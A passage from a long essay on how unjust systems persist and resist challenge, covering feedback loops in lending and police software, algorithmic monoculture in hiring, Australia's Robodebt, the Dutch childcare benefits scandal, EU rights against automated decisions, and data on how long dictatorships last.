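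A sensible lender would probably compare repayment rates instead of counting repayments. In the urn, this would soon show that both groups repay nine times in ten. But rates can also mislead if the lender always picks the group with the better one. If three of the first ten newcomers default through bad luck, their rate is 70%, so the lender goes back to the established families and never makes the further loans to newcomers that might have corrected the figure. A group that has been lucky keeps getting loans, which tends to bring its rate down to its true level. Underestimates of a group's reliability can therefore last longer than overestimates.

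### Police patrols and self-fulfilling predictions

Ensign and colleagues developed their model for software that directs police patrols. Officers find crime only where they go, and the crimes they find help determine where they go next. The simulation used data from Oakland, California, where one district had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven. Estimates of drug use suggested that the two differed much less, and that the second should get 39% of the patrols they shared. When the software learned only from crimes that officers had found, it eventually sent nearly every patrol to the first district. Adding residents' reports reduced the error but didn't remove it, while the correction brought the patrols close to the right proportions.

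These are simulations, and they assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search some people more than others, the correction may not be enough.

Ensign and colleagues also proved that a small real difference between two districts can eventually send every patrol to one of them. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, even though the software sends them in proportion to its records. This can take a very long time. A rough calculation from their equations suggests that the 10% district's record must grow about a thousandfold each time the odds of a patrol going to the 11% district double. A police force would probably have replaced the software by then. The theorem is still a good reason to distrust such a system, though it doesn't reliably predict what the system will do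 in the next five years.

In the urn, the lenders' decisions affect only what they know about borrowers, but lending decisions often affect how borrowers behave as well. Suppose that newcomers default 10% of the time when they pay 8% interest, and 30% of the time when they pay 25%, because some of them can't afford the higher instalments. If a lender expects 30% to default and therefore charges 25%, the forecast will prove right, but so would a forecast of 10% if it led the lender to charge 8%.

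Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this problem in general terms in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data won't change it. They showed that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if predictions affect people only weakly and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the effect is strong, there may be several stable models, as in the example of the two interest rates, or retraining may never reach one. A stable model needn't have the lowest error, let alone be the best one for the people it is used on. An auditor who only checked the lender's forecasts against actual defaults would find nothing wrong with the 25% rate.

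### When everyone uses the same model

A household turned down by one of the twelve lenders can expect the rest to turn it down too, because all of them look at past credit. Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The comparison is with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can all adopt the same algorithm even though this leaves them worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they may hire weaker people on average than if each had used its own method, because two independent opinions contain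 more information than one opinion used twice.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an employer who screens applicants by an arbitrary criterion does limited harm as long as other employers use different ones. If all employers adopt the same arbitrary criterion, they shut some applicants out of a large part of life for no good reason.

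Researchers have since begun to measure this. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used records of more than three million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one company, pymetrics, which asked applicants to play online games and recommended some of those who played. Employers usually rejected the others without looking at their applications. Pymetrics kept the results for 330 days, so anyone who applied to another of these employers in that time was judged on the same results.

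Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. With an average rejection rate of 42%, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times if the decisions had been independent. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, also more than expected by chance. The researchers then ran the software on a sample of 939 applicants for every position they could simulate. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 11% of the models. But an applicant would need to try about 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

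Some of this agreement may be justified, since a person who is bad at one job may be bad at similar ones, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications, designed to be about equally appealing, to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment looked independent, but employers had less reason to agree about such similar applications. The comparison therefore suggests that a shared supplier increases agreement, but it can't show by how much.

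Using different suppliers may not help much if their products make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. However, all the firms had the same job description, so considerable agreement was to be expected.

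Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten openly available models before and after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to come from models getting better at recognising relevant skills, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older people, and at least nine models then rejected 20.1% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

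Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whatever software the employers use. The first firm hires its favourite, and the second hires the best of those who remain. Monoculture may change which ten are left out, but it isn't clear that they will be the same ten every year or will come from one social group.

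This reply is strong when the number of places is fixed. Loans aren't limited in this way, because a lender with enough money can lend to everyone it expects will repay it. If twelve lenders all wrongly expect the same 360 households not to repay, those loans don't go to anyone else, and the town has fewer shops.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the worry that monoculture discourages experiments. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options, each taking whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same results, an early run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better option permanently. If separate groups learn only from their own members, it is more likely that at least one group keeps trying the better option, and society more often finds out which option is better.

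A firm that looks where the others don't can profit from the people they overlook, and Hedden and Raghavan expect this to limit the damage. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that firms also have reason to differ because they waste effort when they all interview the same applicant. Both incentives depend on the firm being able to keep the people it finds. An employer who discovers a good worker may have her for years before a rival notices. The lenders can't keep a good borrower to themselves this way because they share their records.

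### Leads that are lost

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS. Video recorders had strong increasing returns, because shops stocked more films for the more popular format. Sony's head start might therefore have protected Betamax, but VHS tapes could record for longer and JVC licensed its format to more manufacturers. Once VHS was ahead, increasing returns helped it displace Betamax.

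A newcomer can sometimes beat a much larger rival by first winning a small group whose members care mostly about each other. People join a social network because others are already on it, so a large network is hard to displace. MySpace was the largest in the United States when Facebook was still mainly for students. But a Harvard student in 2004 needed only her classmates, and most of them were on Facebook within weeks. In the lenders' town, a credit union for one street might succeed in the same way if neighbours knew enough about each other to lend without a file.

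New technology can also make an old advantage worthless. However, Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, observes that AI generally gives the most power to people who are already advantaged, because they have the best access to it. He adds that language models might greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer or other professional adviser. Which effect is larger will depend partly on who owns the models and what they charge.

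Leads that lasted also get more attention than leads that didn't, which makes entrenchment look more common than it is. Historians have written a lot about QWERTY, but hardly anyone studies the many early typewriter layouts that were sold and then forgotten. The urn is useful here because it includes the leads that didn't last. Even there, the group that started behind came out ahead in about a quarter of the towns.

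But a new leader's position isn't necessarily weaker than the old one's. Like MySpace's users before them, Facebook's users couldn't leave without losing touch with their friends. If newcomers overtook the forty families in the lenders' town, a first loan would be no easier to get.

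## Why such systems are hard to contest

A household that the lenders turn down can complain freely and will probably get a polite reply. In the mayor's town, a family that complains could lose its loan, though everyone there knows whom to complain about. Contestation means a challenge that can change a decision or the rule behind it, and freedom to complain is only part of that. Challengers also need someone to address, a reason to dispute the decision, a forum that will hear them, allies who can see that they share a grievance, and a remedy that changes the rule as well as the outcome of their own case.

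| What challengers need | In the mayor's town | In the lenders' town |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to address | The mayor | A clerk who applied the score correctly |
| A reason to dispute | He favours his friends, which is easy to explain and risky to prove | The score is accurate, so they have to object to scoring itself |
| A forum | A council and an auditor that he controls | Twelve complaints desks that check the file for errors |
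| Allies | Plenty of people, who hide what they think | 360 households, most of which think the problem is their own record |
| A remedy that reaches the rule | Replacing the mayor, or frightening him | A law, or an agreement among all twelve lenders |

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran asked why hardly anyone had foreseen the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. He argued that people who risk punishment for dissent pretend to support a regime they dislike, which he called preference falsification. Many of them would protest openly if enough others did, but nobody can tell how many people feel that way.

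Kuran illustrated this with a society of ten people. One protests whatever the others do. Each of the rest will join only when the share of people protesting reaches a certain level, which is 20% for the two most willing and higher for the others. One protester is only 10%, so no one else joins. But if one of those two becomes slightly angrier and will join at 10%, there are two protesters, which is enough to bring in the next person. Each new protester then brings in another, until nine of the ten are protesting. The theory can't predict revolutions, because people's levels are hidden, but it explains how a tyranny can look secure until shortly before it falls. The officials and soldiers a ruler depends on may also be pretending to support the regime.

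The 360 households have little to fear from complaining, but each refusal seems to concern only the household that receives it. People in a crowd can see how many others are angry, but these households receive separate letters, each giving a reason specific to the applicant. A family that believes its own record is the problem will try to improve that record rather than contest the system.

### Rule by nobody

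In *Economy and Society*, Weber argued that a fully established bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy. A single official can neither stop it nor redirect it, and has a career to protect. The public can't do without its services. Officials also know more than the politicians above them, and they use official secrecy to protect that advantage.

A bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army can usually keep a country's administration and replace only the people at the top. Weber pointed out that France had kept essentially the same administration since Napoleon despite many changes of ruler. In his account, bureaucracy is hard to abolish but fairly easy to take over, so its durability doesn't show that nobody is in charge of it.

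In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. If tyranny is government that doesn't have to give an account of itself, she argued, then rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because people have no one they can even ask to answer for what happens. She suspected that this helped cause the unrest of the 1960s.

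Arendt's conclusion depends on defining tyranny as government that doesn't answer for its actions. A dictator who shoots people for demanding answers is also unaccountable, and most people would prefer an office that ignores them. Arendt also held individual officials responsible. In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), she wrote that a court will ask a man who says he was only a cog why he became one. Rule by nobody describes well what citizens face when they try to complain, but an investigator has to find out whether anyone actually made the decision.

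### Many hands and accountability sinks

An investigator will soon face what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the results. One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, even if that person knew nothing. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which in practice excuses each member.

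Thompson preferred to examine individuals. An official is responsible to the extent that he contributed to the result, unless he acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. The excuse that somebody else would have done the same doesn't clear him, because it describes his replacement's conduct. Officials may also be responsible for leaving a defective procedure in place when they could have foreseen the harm. Establishing individual responsibility takes a great deal of evidence, and the officials usually have most of it.

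When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to assign responsibility afterwards. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, was more concerned with complaints that have no effect while the harm continues. He described "accountability sinks", arrangements that keep the people harmed by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled shouts at a gate attendant, but she didn't cancel the flight, can't reverse the decision and has no way to pass his complaint on to someone who could.

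Davies proposed that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, a manager who replaces his staff's judgement with a rule makes them less accountable, which may be what he wants. He may also have good reasons, since a fixed rule can stop a clerk from favouring her cousins and protect her from angry customers. The rule does harm when a case arises that the people who wrote it didn't expect. Davies gives the example of airline staff at Amsterdam's airport who, in 1999, put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers.

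### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover suspected social security overpayments. People's entitlements depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had records only of what employers had paid them over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported at the time.

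Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she reported nothing. In the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge points out that many people on benefits have casual or irregular work, and that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

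The department then asked the person to explain the difference. Before Robodebt, officials had studied the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers, according to the royal commission report quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Robodebt left this work to the recipients, who might have to show what they had earned five years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, they owed a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department could take the money from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

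In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Many people who challenged their debts won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging wasn't a sufficient basis for a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings on benefits, and the department didn't appeal to the level that published its rulings, so people who received letters later couldn't find out that others had already won.

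Other warnings were no more effective. In January 2017, a Centrelink employee told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. According to Self Employed Australia's extracts, staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Within fifteen minutes of learning about the employee's claim, the minister, Alan Tudge, had dictated a response that didn't mention incorrect debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year, but the two departments involved misled his office, and one of them concealed legal advice from 2014 that had questioned averaging. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. Officials may have reviewed those cases individually, but they never reviewed the scheme in response.

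The use of averaging ended when a case reached a court that could rule on the method. In the first case, the government had cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could decide whether it was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. This prompted the government to ask its Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaging alone couldn't support a debt. In November the government dropped the practice and conceded Amato's case.

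The government agreed to refund the A$751 million and paid A$112 million more to settle a class action in 2021. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. If they all qualify, each will receive around A$3,500 on average after the litigation funder takes A$35 million. The last payments are due in 2028. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

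### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, parents who received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000 had to pay the remaining €2,000 themselves. If they could prove only €1,500 of that payment, they had to return the entire €10,000. A missing signature could have the same effect. Officials also refused a normal repayment plan to parents who they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

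Software affected which parents came under suspicion. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that from 2013 gave applications a risk score and counted not being Dutch as a risk factor. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them the reasons for a score. The ruinous demands themselves came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials had read into the law. In 2014, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families only because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

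Parents who objected could wait years for an answer, and the tax administration sometimes gave the courts incomplete files. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017, the national ombudsman called for compensation in the Eindhoven case. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, gave similar advice that year, but her superiors ignored it and her memo became public only in 2020.

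The Dutch parents' shared grievance was easier to see than that of Robodebt's targets, because the tax administration had stopped the benefits of a whole group. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, could compare their files and find the same treatment in each. She took the cases to court, two members of parliament kept questioning ministers, and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found.

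A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised every affected parent at least €30,000, and more to those who could show greater losses. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the compensation scheme is costing billions of euros.

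### Did nobody decide?

In Australia, investigators could trace the crucial decision almost to the day. According to the passages Beach quotes from the royal commission, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document which said the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for cabinet said it wouldn't. To get around the difficulty, the proposal left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

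It took an inquiry with the power to demand documents to uncover more evidence of what officials knew about the Robodebt scheme. In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered thousands of new documents. Lawyers for the recipients used them to accuse five senior officials, whom Beach identifies by post, of misfeasance in public office. This requires at least reckless indifference to whether one's actions are lawful. The government settled before a trial, so no court has decided whether the accusation is true.

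The royal commission also referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in 2024 to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the NACC as saying that the royal commission had already explored the six people's conduct and that the NACC couldn't impose a sanction anyway. The NACC's inspector found that its head had committed "officer misconduct" by failing to remove himself fully from this decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first*. A second investigation heard its 39 witnesses in private. An opinion piece, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, complained that the resulting 2026 report all but exonerated Morrison and the department's former head.

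The Dutch inquiry blamed the cabinet, the parliament that had passed the harsh laws and the judges who had upheld them. Responsibility was shared, but each institution was identifiable and could have made a different decision. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration. Two months after his cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election, and he went on to form the next government.

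So in both countries, somebody had decided. Arendt's phrase better describes the aftermath, when it was known who had decided but hardly anyone faced a penalty. Both cases also concern governments, which have ministers in charge and keep records of their meetings. By contrast, a royal commission on the lenders' town could read every email the twelve lenders sent and still not find a decision to exclude 360 households.

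### Explanations owed to everyone

If officials can hide a rule's basis for years, one remedy is to make them explain it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that people who govern with computers owe explanations first to the political community as a whole, whereas most proposals would give them to the person a decision affects.

Lazar starts from the claim that any power over others needs justifying, because it threatens their freedom, their equality and their control over their shared life. Besides producing good results, the powerful must follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise that power, which in a democracy means that the public has authorised them. But the public can't authorise something it has no means of checking. In Lazar's example, a town secretly picks 100 litter constables by computer and keeps no record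 of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, she can't tell whether he is really a constable, so Lazar concludes that he has no authority over her.

A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn from these explanations which rule the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who approved each step. The explanations don't have to describe the inner workings of a model. A record of these approvals is an audit trail, which would help with the problem of many hands. If publishing the rule would help people cheat, officials can explain it privately to elected representatives.

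Lazar's account fits Robodebt well because the government was collecting unlawful debts in every citizen's name, which gave all citizens, not only the recipients, grounds for complaint. The account is also realistic about what individuals can do. A recipient who understood exactly how averaging had produced her debt might still not have known that it was unlawful, whereas a parliamentary committee with the same information could have asked whether it was.

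However, an explanation achieves little if the people who receive it can't change the rule. Journalists had explained averaging to the whole country by early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. Lazar can fairly reply that explanation was never supposed to be enough, since he also requires ways to challenge decisions and replace the people who make them. But then restraining power depends mostly on those other requirements.

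Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that people are free only if they have some means of holding algorithms and their developers to account. He discusses a rival argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will of its own, needs no official's discretion and doesn't get hungry or proud. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, which lets them challenge the results. The lenders' town doesn't meet this condition, even if its lenders explain their scores clearly.

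### Rights against automated decisions in Europe

European law gives individuals some of the strongest rights to challenge a computer's decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under its Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make the exception for contracts easier to use.)

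EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to leave a loophole when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold credit scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighed her data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank, however, couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed the gap in accountability created by dividing the work between two companies.

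The court ruled on explanations again in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

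Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, which Article 22 often doesn't. But it applies only to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and public benefits, and only if the decision has a serious effect. Most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Since Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, people probably can't rely on it before then.

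If the lenders' town were in the EU, a rejected household could use these rights to get a truthful explanation, that it has never repaid a loan. It could also ask for a person to review the file, but the reviewer would find the same lack of repayment history. Individual rights work well for correcting errors and exposing secret criteria, but much less well against a rule that the lenders apply openly and correctly.

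### Changing the rule itself

Collective appeals let people challenge a rule together instead of disputing each decision separately. The first Robodebt settlement came with court declarations that debts based on averaging alone were invalid. It compensated about 394,000 people, few of whom could have afforded to sue. But the judge thought the case would probably never have reached court without a law firm willing to be paid only if it won. Tribunals are a cheaper route. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that they publish significant rulings on benefits, and that departments tell senior officials about them. A department head who knew in 2017 that tribunals kept rejecting averaging would have found it much harder to claim ignorance later.

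The 360 households have a more basic problem, because it is usually legal to refuse a loan to someone without a credit record, and a class action requires that the defendant broke a law. The households could sue together only if a legislature first required lenders to consider other evidence, such as rent payments, and the lenders ignored that evidence.

An independent audit can proceed without a complaint, but it needs access to information, as the Ombudsman's experience showed. The royal commission therefore proposed a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for him to obtain information, and a body to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical quality. IDM noted in 2024 that the government hadn't yet created the audit body. In the lenders' town, auditors would also have to order some experimental loans or use evidence from elsewhere, because the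 lenders' records don't cover the households they turn away.

Robodebt shows that an expiry date, or sunset clause, achieves little if renewal is automatic. The government extended the scheme to further tax years in 2015 and again in the following financial year, and each time the expected savings counted in its favour. A better clause would let the scheme lapse unless an outside body had published the scheme's error rate and the results of appeals. Even then, sunset clauses can harm the people they are supposed to help. For example, if a law protecting tenants expires every five years, landlords can end it by blocking a single renewal.

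Naming a responsible official in advance would give people someone to address and spare investigators some of the work that Thompson described. By Davies' principle, the official must be able to stop the system, or people would be appealing to someone who can't change the outcome. The official also needs a reason to care about what happens after changing jobs. Robodebt already had ministers and department heads who were formally responsible for it, but some of them had moved on long before the inquiry began. The royal commission recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary findings against them.

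No official in the lenders' town can order all twelve lenders to change how they score applicants, so the legislature would have to create one, such as a credit regulator. The households would then have someone to complain to. The lenders could lobby the same regulator, and they have more money for lawyers and a better idea of what to ask for, so the regulator would have to publish records of its meetings with them and give the households a right to appeal its decisions.

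## Which lasts longer, and which is worse?

The mayor's system of government may outlive him, so the lenders' scoring rule won't necessarily last longer, even though it can go on indefinitely. The mayor's system may also do more harm in a year than the scoring rule does in ten.

### How long dictatorships last

To study how such systems end, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded the start and end dates of 280 autocratic regimes in *New Data Set*. The data cover countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They defined a regime by its written or unwritten rules about which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran's regime stayed the same when the last shah succeeded his father. It changed in 1979, when clerics took power, although Iran had no democratic government in between.

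How long dictatorship lasts depends on whether one counts the leader, the regime or the unbroken period of autocracy. Dictators held office for about seven years on average before being removed. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median unbroken period of autocracy lasted 28 years, according to the Polity index, a common measure of how democratic a country is. The last figure is much higher because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

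How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its type. About 2% of monarchies collapsed in a given year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. The median duration was only eight years for military regimes and for personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments. The mayor's town is a personalist regime, so thirty years is a long time for it to last.

These figures involve some judgement. For example, Geddes and colleagues count a coup as a change of regime if it brings officers from a different ethnic group to power, but not if the new leader comes from the old one's inner circle. The period after 1945 may also be unusual. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds since 1789, reports that the frequency of breakdowns has risen and fallen in cycles, so a rate from one period may not hold in the next.

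### When a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) found in *When Dictators Die* that a ruler's death seldom brings down an autocratic regime, although it is supposed to be the weak point of personal rule. Their summary for general readers, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The same regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

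A dying dictator leaves behind people who supported him to the end. They want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution required power to pass to the chairman of the senate. It went to the prime minister instead, with little upheaval.

This comparison doesn't show that a death makes a regime safer. Rulers who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others, so their regimes were probably more secure to begin with. A coup or revolt also suggests that the regime was already in trouble. Still, the committee in the mayor's town would probably survive his death. Collapse is somewhat more likely there than in most dictatorships, because 22% of highly personalised regimes collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another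 institution to manage the succession.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at how long-serving rulers have left office since the Cold War, leaving out monarchs. After a ruler of twenty years or more had gone, by whatever route, the same regime continued in 45% of cases, a new autocracy replaced it in 31%, and democracy followed in 24%. After shorter reigns, democracy followed in 48%. Long-serving rulers hollow out institutions and sideline competent officials to protect themselves, and a new democracy then has little to build on. (For personalist rulers aged 65 or over, democracy followed in only 8% of cases, but there can't have been many of them.)

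Repression tended to ease in the five years after a ruler left, especially if he had ruled for twenty years or more. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that this may partly be a return to normal, because long-serving rulers become harsher towards the end. Even so, a change of ruler that doesn't end a dictatorship often makes it milder, which affects any estimate of the total harm.

### Advantages that outlive regimes

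Florence has an unusually long record of what happens to favoured families. In 1427 the city, short of money after its wars with Milan, surveyed the wealth and occupations of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared these households with people who had the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records. They had no family trees, so they used the survey to estimate how well off people with each surname were in 1427, and tested whether this predicted how well off people with that surname were in 2011.

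Families' economic advantages persisted slightly. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, which means that if one surname's earnings in 1427 were 10% higher than another's, its bearers today earn about 0.4% more. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than those whose ancestors were at the 10th. For property wealth, the difference is 12%. People are also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if many people with their surname were in the same occupation in 1427.

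Even a 5% effect is surprising after so long, when one would expect none. If children inherited half of their parents' advantage in each generation, about a millionth of it would be left after twenty generations. For 4% to be left, each generation would have to keep about 85%. Barone and Mocetti think that there was much less social mobility in fifteenth-century Florence than there is today, and that grandparents may influence their grandchildren directly as well as through the parents.

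A shared surname doesn't prove descent, and a family may have arrived in Florence long after 1427. To test whether the link depended on who had which surname, Barone and Mocetti shuffled surnames at random among modern taxpayers a million times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Giving more weight to rare or typically Florentine surnames made the link slightly stronger. Missing families are a harder problem. Fewer than half of the 1427 surnames appear in the modern data, and the estimate is biased if the missing families did unusually badly or well. The tests are reassuring, but Barone and Mocetti accept that they can't fully rule out this bias.

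Florence has since been a republic, a duchy, a French possession and part of a kingdom, a fascist state and a modern democracy, but none of those governments tried very hard to ruin its old families. China's Communist government did try to ruin its old elite. It took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and their children faced discrimination during the Cultural Revolution. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied these families' descendants. The revolutions made people more equal for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues found signs that families passed on skills and attitudes, and that networks of relatives survived. Their data can't include families who fled abroad or left no descendants.

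The figures of six centuries and 14 years don't show that power without a ruler lasts forty times as long, because they come from studies that measure different things. The regime data measure how long a set of rules lasted. In Florence, the guilds and laws of 1427 are long gone, but a faint advantage passed from one arrangement to the next. Some of that advantage comes from parents helping their children, which would happen under any tolerable government. Nobody has compiled a list of 280 arrangements like the lenders' town, with start and end dates. The family studies do show that the advantages people held under a ruler, or even a whole ruling class, can survive its removal.

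### Severity multiplied by duration

A simple way to compare two evils is to multiply the harm each does in a year by the number of years it is likely to last. If an evil has the same chance of ending every year, its expected duration in years is one divided by that chance. A tyranny with a 5% chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average, and an unjust market rule with a 0.5% chance lasts 200.

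In this invented example, the tyranny does ten units of harm a year and the market rule does two.

| | Yearly chance of ending | Expected duration | Harm per year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | 5% | 20 years | 10 | 200 |
| Tyranny, if half of all endings bring another one | 2.5% | 40 years | 10 | 400 |
| Market rule | 0.5% | 200 years | 2 | 400 |

The market rule is only a fifth as bad in any one year, but it does twice as much harm in total as a single tyranny. If half of all tyrannies give way to another tyranny, as roughly half of autocratic regimes did, the two do equal harm. The 5% is within the range that Geddes and colleagues found for real regimes. The 0.5% and the units of harm are made up, and other numbers could give any result.

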